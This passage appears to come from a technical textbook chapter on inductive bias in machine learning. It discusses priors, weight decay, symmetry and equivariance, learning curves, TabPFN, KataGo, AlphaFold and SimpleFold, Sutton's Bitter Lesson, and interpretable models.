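The researchers ran a version of this test with points on a plane. A linear model behaved like the rule-finder, and a method that compares each new point with the training points relied on similarity. Neural networks fell in between, and larger ones relied more on similarity. An architecture's specification doesn't show any of this, so a team that wants to know has to test for it.

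### Altered copies

Many teams enlarge their training data with altered copies of the photographs, a practice called data augmentation. A mirror image of a diseased leaf keeps its label, because the disease does not depend on left and right. Mirroring would be a mistake with handwriting, where a mirrored "b" is a "d". Teams often shift the colours at random too, so that the network works under different lighting. On soybean seeds, that would train the network to ignore purple, which is the main sign of purple seed stain.

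### The loss, and the belief behind weight decay

The choice of loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is also an assumption. A team that predicts a number, such as a field's yield, will usually square each error. This is right if the measurements scatter around the true values in a bell curve of constant width. But squaring makes an error of 10 count a hundred times as much as an error of 1, so a few badly recorded yields can distort the whole model.

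Most teams add a regularizer, a penalty that depends on the weights and not on the data. The commonest is weight decay, and it corresponds to a definite belief about the weights. By Bayes's rule, the probability of the weights w given the data is proportional to p(data | w) · p(w), where p(w) is the prior, the probability that the team would give those weights before seeing any data. The most probable weights are therefore the ones that minimize

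−log p(data | w) − log p(w)

The first term is the ordinary loss. For the second, suppose the team believes that each weight comes independently from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean zero and variance s². The probability of a single weight is then proportional to exp(−wⱼ²/(2s²)). Multiplying these probabilities and taking the logarithm gives

−log p(w) = |w|²/(2s²) + a constant

where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. The slope of this penalty is wⱼ/s², so each training step of size r multiplies every weight by 1 − r/s², on top of the adjustment that comes from the data. Hence the name "decay". This is the setting that removed the memorized answers from Nanda's addition network.

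A smaller variance, s², means the team believes more firmly that the weights are near zero. A weight of 2 adds 2 to the penalty if s = 1, but 200 if s = 0.1. The loss term is a sum over the training cases, so it grows with more data while the penalty does not, and the prior matters less. In practice, hardly anyone holds a belief about individual weights. People try several penalties and keep the one with the best validation score, but each of them still favours the functions that small weights can produce.

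### Restrictions and preferences

A convolution excludes some functions from those a model can learn, while weight decay only penalizes some functions more than others. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) calls the first a restriction bias and the second a soft inductive bias, and argues that soft biases are nearly always better.

Wilson illustrates this with curves. To keep a curve from wiggling through every point, people traditionally restrict it to low powers of x, as in a quadratic. Wilson allows powers up to 15 but adds a penalty of γʲwⱼ² for the coefficient of xʲ, with γ greater than 1. If γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 adds a penalty of 2 on x and 32,768 on x¹⁵. Points along a straight line then produce a straight line, because the higher powers would add a large penalty without improving the fit. The curve can still use those powers when enough data support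 a complicated pattern. On three test problems, the penalized curve did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized fifteenth-power curve at every amount of data. Ordinary weight decay would not have the same effect, because it penalizes every coefficient alike, which amounts to assuming that a large coefficient on x¹⁵ is as plausible as a steep slope.

Wilson suggests softening the convolution in the same way, by starting from a dense layer and penalizing any weight that a convolution would lack and any difference between weights that it would share. Very large penalties make the layer practically a convolution, while with moderate ones it can depart from a convolution where that fits the images better.

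Wilson's conclusion that restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable seems too strong. The softened layer has 50 million weights to store and train instead of 432. Data can also override a preference, which is a drawback when the data are misleading. For example, 14,000 pneumonia records would have overridden a mild preference against the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, whereas a prohibition would have kept the model from learning it.

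### Where training starts and stops

The optimizer, which adjusts the weights, can favour some solutions even when the loss contains no penalty. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has a single training case, in which both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. Gradient descent, the standard optimizer, changes both weights by equal amounts here because changing either one has the same effect on the error. It ends at (1, 1) if it starts from (0, 0), and at (2.5, −0.5) if it starts from (3, 0). For a new case in which the first input is 1 and the second is 0, these two models predict 1 and 2.5.

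In both runs, the optimizer finds the perfect fit nearest to its starting point, much as if the team had used a prior centred there. Stopping before the fit is perfect keeps the weights even closer to that point. Large networks have the same tendency, but nobody can work out its effects as precisely.

Pretraining is a way to choose a network's initial weights deliberately. A team with 30,000 leaf photographs would often start from a network already trained on ImageNet, assuming that the edges and textures that distinguish dogs from cars will also help identify leaf spots.

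### Stating facts outright

Some assumptions are facts about the subject that an expert can write down. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned which bonds tend to break in a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules apart and records the masses of the fragments. The program learned from molecules of known structure and their recorded fragments. Several different breakages can explain the same fragment, so chemists supplied general facts such as "double bonds rarely break", and the program discarded explanations that conflicted with them. A molecule with 20 bonds has 210 ways to break one or two. If five of the bonds are double and the program rules those out, 120 remain. But this treats "rarely" as "never", so the program will miss the cases where a double bond does break.

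Inductive logic programming extends this approach to any subject that people can describe in logic. The learner receives examples and background knowledge, both as logical statements. It searches for rules that, combined with the background knowledge, imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Suppose a farmer records which fields became infected this year, which were infected last year, and which fields border each other. The learner could find the rule "a field becomes infected if it borders a field that was infected last year". A learner that works from a table with one row per field could not find this rule unless somebody had added a column for infected neighbours. The rule is also easy to read, because it uses the farmer's terms.

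The designer of such a system can also specify which forms of rule the learner may consider, as in GRENDEL, one of the systems in Gordon and desJardins's survey. Another, KBANN, translated an expert's if-then rules into the starting weights of a neural network. Training could then revise those weights.

### A prior made of invented tables

People who cannot write their assumptions down as facts or as a formula can instead write a program that generates examples of what they expect. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) did this in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. They trained TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables, on about 100 million tables, all synthetic.

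To make one table, their program first draws a random graph of causes and effects. It feeds random numbers into the nodes that have no causes and passes the values along the arrows. Each arrow transforms them, for example with a small random neural network or a random decision tree, and adds noise. The program then picks some nodes at random as the columns and another as the target. Some graphs have parts with no connection to the target, so some columns don't help predict it, as in real tables. To fill each row, the program passes fresh random numbers through the same graph. Finally, it may distort some columns, round them into bins or delete entries.

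The transformer is trained to predict hidden targets in a table, which takes two weeks on eight graphics cards. A user with 300 diagnosed soybean plants can then give it the data on those plants along with the undiagnosed ones, and it predicts the missing diagnoses in one pass, without further training.

*TabClustPFN* (2026), which extends the method to grouping unlabelled cases, gives a compact formula for what TabPFN approximates:

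p(y | x, D) = ∫ π(y | x) · p(π | D) dπ

Here D is the user's table, and π is a process that could have produced it. The formula averages the predictions of all such processes, weighting each by its probability given the table. Each process's prior probability depends on how often the table-making program would generate that process.

This prior contains many general expectations but no facts about plants or loans. The expectations are that a few variables influence one another through fairly simple steps, that some columns are irrelevant, and that the order of rows and columns means nothing. *TabStruct* (2025) notes that the tables have no real-world meaning, and infers from TabPFN's success that random causal graphs still capture much of the structure of real ones.

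Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. For each dataset, they rescaled the scores so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0, which can make small differences look large. On the 29 classification datasets, TabPFN averaged 0.939 in about three seconds. CatBoost, a strong tree-based method, averaged 0.752 with its default settings and 0.822 after four hours of tuning. Given half the training data, TabPFN also matched untuned CatBoost. The researchers expect tree methods to do better on larger datasets and on functions with many abrupt jumps. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports no advantage over older methods in medicine.

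A later version, TabPFN v2.5, had the lowest average error in a comparison on 13 small regression datasets in *Use What You Know* (2026). The paper also notes that such priors are limited because their tables, though generated from causal graphs, contain only observations and never show the effect of intervening to change a variable. Given the pneumonia records, TabPFN would presumably predict low risk for asthmatics, as any other accurate model would.

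### Teaching a network to expect simple languages

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried to transfer an existing prior into a network. The prior came from a Bayesian program that learns formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an abstract rule, such as "one or more copies of AB". The program builds its rules from a few basic operations and assigns higher probability to rules with fewer operations. It can learn many such languages from ten or fewer strings, but would be far too slow for English.

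The researchers sampled languages from a similar prior and used them to adjust a network's starting weights. In each of 25,000 rounds, they picked a language, trained a copy of the network on some of its strings and tested the copy on others. They then changed the original's starting weights so that a fresh copy would have learned that language better. Afterwards, the network learned 56 test languages from about as few examples as the Bayesian program, while an ordinary network needed roughly ten times as many. The adjusted network took at most five minutes per language, compared with up to seven days for the Bayesian program.

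The benefit for English was much smaller. After training on 8.6 million words of parents' speech to children, the network's perplexity (roughly, the number of words it is choosing among at each step) was 19.66, compared with 19.75 for an ordinary network. The gap could be wider with less data. In the preprint of the same title, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) report 51.2 compared with 57.4 for a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text.

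Critics doubt that the network acquired a preference for simplicity. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, repeated the procedure with samples that favoured complex languages, and the networks performed just as well. Even a single language could help as much as 5,000, if it required a useful skill such as counting. The benefit disappeared in a type of network that has trouble counting. The researchers conclude that the rounds of practice build reusable mechanisms, such as counters, into the starting weights.

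When McCoy and Griffiths removed repetition from the basic operations, the network became much slower at learning languages that need it. This result fits either account, since a network that has never practised repetition would lack both the expectation of it and the mechanism for it.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that a prior spreads probability over many hypotheses and affects what training minimizes, whereas McCoy and Griffiths' method only picks a starting point. McCoy and Griffiths trained the network on small samples for only 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues trained it for longer, it began to memorize its examples, which a Bayesian learner would normally resist, and got worse on new strings.

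They also tested the language in which some number of A's is followed by the same number of B's. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 A's, the network put the end of the string in the right place for up to 38 A's but failed at every greater length, up to 1,000 A's. The Bayesian program had learned the exact rule. The network could not have reached 38 by memorization alone, so its starting weights supplied a useful assumption, but a weaker one than the researchers had meant to transfer.

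### Choosing among assumptions by validation

A team can make some of these choices by trying several options and comparing validation scores. Gordon and desJardins describe this as a search on two levels. Training searches for a model within one set of assumptions, and cross-validation searches among the sets. Someone has to supply the list of sets to compare. A program could search for a better list, but someone would still have to define which lists it can consider. Gordon and desJardins knew of no system with more than these three levels of search.

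If the soybean team tries a thousand settings, all for convolutional networks, the validation scores can show which is best, but not whether a different architecture would have been better. The scores will reveal some mistakes. If random colour changes have taught the network to ignore purple, it will do badly on validation photographs of stained seeds, and the team can drop the colour changes. But if the pathologists have consistently mistaken one disease for another, the scores will not reveal it, because the validation labels contain the same error.

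## How much prior structure improves learning, and when data replace it

The assumptions that give the best validation score with a thousand training cases may not be the best with a million. Strong assumptions usually help most when data are scarce, but if they are even slightly wrong, they can limit a model's performance once data are plentiful.

### Two learning curves

Suppose two learners train on the same n cases. One is flexible, and its error is 1.0/√n. The other has prior structure built in, and its error is 0.5/√n + 0.01.

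The terms that contain √n are the error from having too few cases. This error shrinks as n grows, because more cases rule out more of the wrong functions. The structured learner has fewer functions to rule out, so it has half as much of this error. The 0.01 is the error of the best function that the structured learner can return. More data won't remove it, because it comes from the learner's slightly wrong assumption. The flexible learner has no such term because its hypothesis space contains the true function.

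| Training cases | Flexible learner's error | Structured learner's error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| 2,500 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.0105 |

The curves cross where 0.5/√n = 0.01, at n = 2,500. A team with the 307 training plants from Michalski's soybean experiment should choose the structured learner, whose error is 0.039, compared with 0.057 for the flexible one. With a million plants, the flexible learner is the better choice because its error is about ten times smaller.

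The crossing point depends heavily on how wrong the assumption is. If the assumption adds only half as much error, 0.005, the curves cross at 10,000 cases, and if it adds 0.001, they cross at 250,000. If the assumption is exactly right, the curves never cross, and the flexible learner always needs four times as many cases to reach the same error.

In this example, both learners improve at the same rate, apart from the fixed difference between them. Real structure can also make the error fall faster, in which case its advantage grows with more data instead of fading.

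### What a symmetry is worth

Some assumptions are exactly right, such as the assumption that turning a soybean seed under the camera doesn't change its disease. A transformation that leaves the right answer unchanged is a symmetry, and a complete set of them is called a group. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group of four. A learner with this symmetry built in treats each photograph as if it were four photographs, one for each rotation.

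Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, prove how much this is worth for one family of learners. The error, beyond what noise makes unavoidable, is at most proportional to

(σ²·V/n)^( s/(s + d/2) )

Here n is the number of training cases and σ² is the variance of the noise in their labels. V and d are the volume and dimension of the input space after merging all inputs that the symmetry makes equivalent, and s is the smoothness of the true function, roughly how many times one can differentiate it.

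A finite group of m transformations divides V by m, which affects the formula like multiplying n by m. The four quarter turns therefore halve the error when the exponent is close to one half, the lowest the theorem allows. The structured learner in the example above, with its 0.5/√n, could have got its advantage this way.

Continuous symmetries, such as rotation by any angle, can also lower the dimension d, which makes the error fall faster. Suppose the inputs have six dimensions, rotations in space remove three of them, and s is 6. The exponent then rises from 0.67 to 0.8, so a learner that uses the symmetry needs about 18 times as much data to cut its error to a tenth, rather than about 32 times as much.

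The theorem covers kernel ridge regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training cases and penalizes complicated functions. The theorem requires independent training cases, inputs from a bounded space, and a true function that is smooth and obeys the symmetry exactly. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also show that no method can guarantee a faster rate under these conditions. The result can guide expectations for neural networks but isn't guaranteed to hold for them, because they behave like kernel methods only in certain regimes.

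*On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021), an analysis of kernel methods, finds that the gain from building in a symmetry approaches the size of the symmetry group only as the number of cases grows. Ten identical atoms, for example, can be listed in 3,628,800 orders, so with enough cases, ignoring the order would have the effect of multiplying the data by nearly that number. A chemist with a few hundred molecules would gain much less.

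Assuming a symmetry that is only nearly right can also do harm. With photographs of whole plants instead of seeds, a learner that ignores quarter turns misses a symptom, because it can't tell a plant that has fallen over from one that is standing.

### Convolutions and transformers

A convolution assumes that useful patterns in an image are small and can appear anywhere, which is roughly true of most photographs. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, tested a network that has to learn this for itself. Their Vision Transformer cuts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into patches, 196 of them if each is 16 pixels wide, and processes them much as a language model processes words. The network can combine information from any of the patches from the first layer, and it starts with no information about which patches are neighbours.

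The researchers trained transformers and ResNets, the standard convolutional networks, on random subsets of a private Google collection of 303 million labelled photographs. They tested how well the learned features worked for classifying ImageNet images from a few examples per class. With 9 million photographs, a transformer did much worse than a ResNet that took slightly longer to run, but with 90 million or more, the transformer did better. On the full collection, transformers needed a quarter to half as much computation as ResNets to reach the same accuracy.

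By then the transformers had learned part of what a convolution assumes. Neighbouring patches had similar position codes, and some attention units in the early layers drew only on nearby patches. Others drew on most of the image, which an early convolutional layer cannot do.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that large-scale training "trumps inductive bias". That was too general, because their ResNets were not the best possible convolutional networks. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presents a redesigned convolutional network that, after pretraining on a large dataset, did as well as or better than Swin Transformers of similar size. Swin Transformers limit attention to small windows, so they have some built-in locality, like convolutional networks. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) pretrained convolutional networks on a much larger dataset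 of about four billion labelled images. Their best network reached 90.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet, and the results matched those reported for Vision Transformers with similar amounts of computation.

Smith and colleagues took the transformers' scores from other papers instead of training both kinds of network side by side, so they could have missed a small difference. Still, if convolution's assumptions reduced accuracy by a large fixed amount, the loss should have shown up with four billion images. The crossing in 2020 probably depended as much on the particular networks as on convolution itself.

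Transformers have nevertheless become the usual choice for large image models, partly for reasons unrelated to learning curves. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that recent chips run transformers especially well, which has widened their lead.

Convolutional networks still have an advantage when data are scarce. *X-Distill* (2026), a paper on vision for robots, gives this as the reason they remain common in medical diagnosis and factory inspection, where large labelled datasets often don't exist. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) reports that they do better than vision transformers when trained from scratch or pretrained on limited data.

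But a team with few images can start from a network that others have trained on millions. *SpiderNets* (2025) describes models that predict how much fear a picture will cause in people with a phobia, trained on only a few hundred labelled images. Medium-sized pretrained transformers offered the best balance of accuracy, data and computation, though a modern convolutional network was also among the most accurate. A small dataset favours convolution most clearly when no suitable pretrained network exists.

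Other researchers put some of the structure back. *IBiT* (2025) adds learned masks to a transformer's attention so that the attention can approximate a convolution, and reports significantly better accuracy on small datasets. *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research* (2026), which deals with street photographs, lists other methods, such as inserting convolutions into the transformer or training it on extra tasks that need no labels.

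### Colliding objects

Locality is only approximately true of images, but many problems in physics have exact symmetries. If you rotate a scene in which two blocks collide, the blocks' later positions rotate with it. A network f is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its prediction in the same way, so that f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every input x and every transformation g in the symmetry group.

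In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared an ordinary transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in space. They simulated 400,000 scenes, each with three to ten solid objects that fall and collide. The networks received the objects' positions at two moments and predicted their positions at the next.

Gravity breaks rotational symmetry because objects fall in only one direction. The researchers restored the symmetry by giving the networks the direction of gravity as an input and rotating it along with everything else.

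The researchers first trained the networks on practically unlimited data, with budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. At every budget, the equivariant network's error was about half the ordinary transformer's. Error falls so slowly with computation on this task that, by the researchers' fitted curve, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error.

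In practice the saving may be much smaller. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, but the equivariant network uses graphics chips less efficiently. They report that two networks with the same theoretical count could differ up to tenfold in actual training time.

It's also unclear whether the advantage would last at larger budgets. The fitted curves are 1.03/C^0.268 for the ordinary transformer and 0.14/C^0.236 for the equivariant one, where C is the number of operations. The two exponents are the same within their margins of error, so the results support a constant advantage over the range tested. The fitted curves cross at about 10²⁷ operations, but this crossing is uncertain because it depends on the small difference between the exponents and is at a hundred million times the largest budget in the experiment.

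The researchers then held computation at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the amount of data. With less data, the equivariant network's lead widened considerably. But the ordinary transformer caught up when it trained on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the scenes for thousands of passes through the data. A team with few scenes and plenty of computing time could therefore get the same benefit without a special architecture.

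Even the ordinary transformer had considerable built-in structure. It ignored the order in which the researchers listed the objects' surfaces, could restrict part of its attention to a single object, and had to move each object as a rigid whole. In early tests, requiring rigidity improved the predictions substantially. The experiment therefore measured the value of adding one more symmetry to a network that already had several useful assumptions.

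### Forces in molecules

Chemists use neural networks to estimate the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms, because calculating them from quantum theory is slow. The energy stays the same when the molecule rotates, and the forces rotate with it. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules and measured how fast their errors fell.

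In each case, when data were the limiting factor, the error was roughly proportional to n^(−b). A larger exponent b means faster learning.

| Network | How it handles rotation | Exponent b for data | Extra data needed to halve the error | Exponent for computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | learns it from data | 0.31 | 9.4 times as much | 0.14 |
| EGNN | built in, using simple arrows | 0.39 | 5.9 times | 0.17 |
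| GemNet-OC | built in, using distances and angles | 0.50 | 4 times | 0.26 |
| eSEN | built in, using detailed directional patterns | 0.75 | 2.5 times | 0.40 |

According to these curves, ten times as much computation cuts the unconstrained network's error by 28 percent and eSEN's by 60 percent. The gap therefore grows with scale, the opposite of what happened in the crossing example. The pattern also held when the researchers measured training time on identical hardware, so the objection about inefficient use of chips does not apply here.

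Rotated copies did not close the gap this time. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used only 1 percent of the molecules and repeated them 100 times, random rotations kept the unconstrained network from memorizing the data, but its exponent for computation stayed at about 0.14 and eSEN's lead kept growing. They also tried a soft version of the symmetry, a penalty for wrong answers on five random rotations of each molecule. Training then took about six times as much computation, and the exponent did not change. This result counts against Wilson's claim that soft biases are nearly always better than built-in ones, although they tried only one such penalty.

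They conclude that researchers should not leave a model to learn fundamental symmetries from data, especially at large scale. Their data support this for force fields, but symmetry may not be the whole explanation, because the four networks differ in other ways. In GemNet-OC, for example, a single step can combine information from four atoms. Giving eSEN more detailed directional patterns also improved its exponent without changing its rotational symmetry, so some of its advantage must come from how it represents molecules.

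The theory of kernel methods also predicts a much smaller effect, because rotation removes only three of the 60 coordinates of a 20-atom molecule. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh acknowledge the mismatch and call for a theory that explains it. Their largest networks had to fit on a single graphics card, so the same slopes may not hold for much larger ones.

### Go

Go is a useful test of domain knowledge because programs can generate their own data by playing against themselves. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to imitate moves from human games and then improved through self-play. It also received inputs that its designers had derived from their knowledge of Go. A year later, AlphaGo Zero, which was given the rules and the positions of the stones and began with random moves, beat the earlier version by 100 games to none.

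AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence against relying on human strategy, but its designers still supplied the rules, a convolutional network and a method for searching possible moves. Learning without human games also took a great deal of computation. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) estimates that the main Go run of AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, took the equivalent of about 41 years on one specialized chip. Facebook's replication, ELF OpenGo, took the equivalent of about 74 years on one graphics card.

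Wu's own program, KataGo, surpassed ELF after 19 days on fewer than 30 such cards, or 1.4 card-years, about one fiftieth of ELF's computation. KataGo also started from random play, without human games, but Wu gave it some knowledge of Go. Its inputs included how many empty points surround each group of stones, which groups are safe whatever the opponent does, and which the opponent can capture in a "ladder", a forced sequence that can run across the board.

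Wu measured what each change contributed by repeating the first two days of training without it and seeing how much longer KataGo took to reach the same strength. Without the Go-specific inputs and two small rules for ending games, KataGo took 1.55 times as long, so Go knowledge accounts for only a small part of the fiftyfold saving.

A second piece of Go knowledge helped slightly more, by a factor of 1.65. A game's result is a single win or loss, which gives a network little information about which of some 250 moves mattered. Wu therefore also trained KataGo to predict the final score and which player would own each of the board's 361 points. If the network misjudged one corner, it got an error signal for that corner. These predictions still helped when KataGo had reached roughly the level of a human professional.

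The four remaining changes would work in many other games, and together they contributed a factor of about 3.6 to the saving. One was to search deeply on only a quarter of the moves and quickly on the rest, so that the program could finish more games. The factors for all six changes multiply to 9.1. Wu attributes the rest of the saving to the changes' growing effect in longer runs and to differences in engineering.

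These comparisons lasted only two days, so they show that the inputs made learning faster, but not that they made the final program stronger. A program without the inputs might eventually catch up. Still, knowledge of the game helped even in Go, where generating data takes only computation.

Even general methods can depend on the game. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes the Go program KataGo as its closest model but warns that the best balance between finishing more games and searching more positions may be different in chess than in Go.

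### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts that shape from the amino acid sequence far more accurately than earlier programs did. Its designers built a lot of knowledge about biology and geometry into it.

The program first looks up related proteins in other species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. The program also keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, which it repeatedly adjusts with "triangle updates". If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C, so the program uses the entries for the first two pairs to correct the entry for A and C. The part that places the amino acids in space is equivariant to rotation, meaning that rotating its input rotates its output in the same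 way.

Later programs removed some of this structure:

| Program | Related proteins | Pair table and triangle updates | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | aligned sequences | yes | built in |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | aligned sequences | yes | learned from rotated copies |
| SimpleFold (2025) | through a language model | no | learned from rotated copies |

AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of complexes in which proteins bind to other molecules. Brehmer and colleagues report that its designers found no benefit from equivariance and trained it on rotated copies of the data instead. Equivariance may contribute less here than in the results on molecular forces because a folding program starts from a sequence, which has no direction in space, whereas a force field starts from a three-dimensional arrangement of atoms.

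*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) went furthest. The program consists of standard transformer blocks and works like an image generator, starting with atoms at random positions and moving them step by step into a shape. The table below gives average TM-scores (1 is a perfect match) for two standard sets of proteins.

| Program | CAMEO22 (183 proteins) | CASP14 (70 harder proteins) |
|---|---|---|
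| AlphaFold 2 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | 0.803 | 0.611 |

SimpleFold, which lacks AlphaFold 2's special parts, comes close to it on the easier set but is far behind on the harder one. Comparing SimpleFold with ESMFold is a fairer test of the pair table, because ESMFold has one but, like SimpleFold, gets its information about related proteins from a language model. SimpleFold does slightly better than ESMFold on the harder set and slightly worse on the easier one, so the pair table does not seem essential to programs of this kind. AlphaFold 2's advantage on the harder set may come more from the aligned sequences than from the pair table, though the programs also differ in size and training.

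SimpleFold also uses more domain knowledge than its architecture suggests. It relies on a language model already trained on protein sequences. Its training rewards correct distances between nearby atoms, and a rule-based chemistry program supplies a typical shape for each amino acid. Most importantly, Wang and colleagues trained the largest version on roughly 9 million structures, of which only about 160,000 had been determined in laboratories. Other programs, mainly AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, had predicted the rest. So SimpleFold learned from millions of predicted structures that triangle updates had helped to produce. Its results show that a plain transformer can learn this knowledge from data, but not that it could have done so from the laboratory structures alone.

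The built-in structure did have drawbacks. Wang and colleagues note that when a protein has few known relatives, programs based on language models tend to outperform those that depend on aligned sequences. AlphaFold 2's training also treats each protein as having a single shape, although real proteins flex. The correlation between predicted flexibility and flexibility in physical simulations was 0.10 for AlphaFold 2 and 0.44 for SimpleFold, which can generate many shapes for the same protein.

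### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, uses cases like Go to argue against building in human knowledge at all. He claims that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computation have been the most effective by a large margin. In his account, building in what researchers know helps at first but later stops helping and even gets in the way, and the breakthrough comes from more search and learning.

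Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In the 1970s, statistical methods that did more computation outperformed speech programs that used knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton attributes this to computation getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers plan as if they had a fixed amount of computation, which makes knowledge look like the only way to improve. On the two learning curves, they are choosing a learner for today's n, although n will soon be far to the right of the crossing point.

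Sutton adds that working on built-in knowledge takes time away from general methods, and that the knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale up. Neither effect appears in the learning curves, and both can matter even when the knowledge is correct.

Sutton's essay is weakest on exact assumptions. He lists symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in, because the world is endlessly complex. But the successful computer vision networks he cites use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", which are built-in symmetries. The directions in which a molecule can point are not endlessly complex either. An exact symmetry adds no fixed error, so it need not become a handicap as computation grows. In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiments, models with a built-in symmetry had an advantage that grew with computation.

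Another reply is that cheaper computation doesn't always bring more data. A Go program can use it to play another million games, but faster chips don't increase the number of patients with a rare disease. A hospital with a few hundred cases may never have enough data to reach the crossing point. The economist DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that computation plus general methods keeps winning but asks how wide a class of problems this holds for, a question Sutton does not answer in his essay.

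*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), a position paper, argues that prior structure made convolutional networks efficient, and that Vision Transformers, which have less of it, depend more on large-scale pretraining. The evidence supports this for small image collections, but a team that can download a pretrained transformer doesn't have to repeat the pretraining.

Some errors are also too harmful to leave until more data correct them. A hospital cannot wait for deaths to correct a model that treats asthma as a good sign, whereas a rule against that inference works from the first day. A less dramatic example comes from force fields, where the forces on atoms must equal the downward slope of the energy, or a simulated molecule can gain or lose energy without a physical cause. Networks that predict forces directly, without this constraint, are much easier to train at scale. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh describe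 a compromise in which researchers train without the constraint first and impose it in a final stage. Most of the training then benefits from scale, and the finished model still satisfies the constraint.

This compromise also shows that people can supply structure through the training data or targets instead of the architecture. Rotated copies of examples add a symmetry to the data, KataGo's ownership predictions add knowledge of Go to the training targets, and TabPFN's training set consists entirely of invented tables that encode general expectations about causes. When a plain transformer succeeds with such help, the bitter lesson is right about architecture, but people have still supplied the knowledge. This may be a good choice, since changing a dataset is easier than redesigning a network, and the network can still learn exceptions.

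### Outside the training range

The learning curves so far measure performance on new cases from the same source as the training data. Structure can matter more when the new cases are different. If an equivariant network has learned to predict a collision between blocks moving from left to right, it predicts the same collision from top to bottom equally well, even if its training data contained no top-to-bottom collisions. This follows from f(g·x) = g·f(x). Nothing makes an ordinary network predict the second collision correctly unless it was trained on similar ones.

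*Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) compares two versions of a sampler that learns to draw samples from complicated probability distributions. One was built to be equivariant to scale, so stretching the distribution stretched its samples by the same amount. The other had to learn about scale from examples. The equivariant version did somewhat worse overall on the family of distributions used in training, but it generalized better to modified ones. The paper suggests that the other version had learned the typical scale of the training family, which helped on that family but hurt its performance on others.

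Anyone who needed a sampler to work beyond the training family would therefore pick the wrong one by using a validation set from that family. The pneumonia models had the same problem.

Learning a symmetry from data doesn't give the same protection. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measures how close image networks are to being equivariant under small shifts and rotations. Network size, the amount of data and the training method could all matter more than the architecture, and some transformers were more equivariant than convolutional networks. But every kind of network was less equivariant on test images, and on images from other sources, than on its training images.

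Convolutional networks had this problem too, because details of their design partly break the symmetry that convolution is meant to guarantee. When an image shifts by a fraction of a pixel, the simple operations between layers can distort fine detail. A team that needs a symmetry to hold in unfamiliar conditions should therefore test the finished network on transformed inputs, even if it built the symmetry in.

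## Models built to be readable, and what they cost in accuracy

A team can limit the learning algorithm to models that people can read, such as short lists of rules, instead of examining a finished network. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, argue that opacity often comes from the hypothesis space and not from the algorithm that searches it, and they propose searching a space that contains only readable functions.

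Limiting a model to a short rule list imposes prior structure, just as a convolution does. But teams choose convolutions because they expect images to have that structure, and short rule lists because people can read them. A disease or a loan default may not follow a short rule, in which case the limit adds an error that more data won't remove.

### Trees and rule lists

A sparse decision tree has few enough leaves to fit on a page. The best-known method for growing trees is CART, which Leo Breiman and three colleagues published in 1984. CART finds the question that best separates the training cases, then does the same within each branch, and never changes an earlier question.

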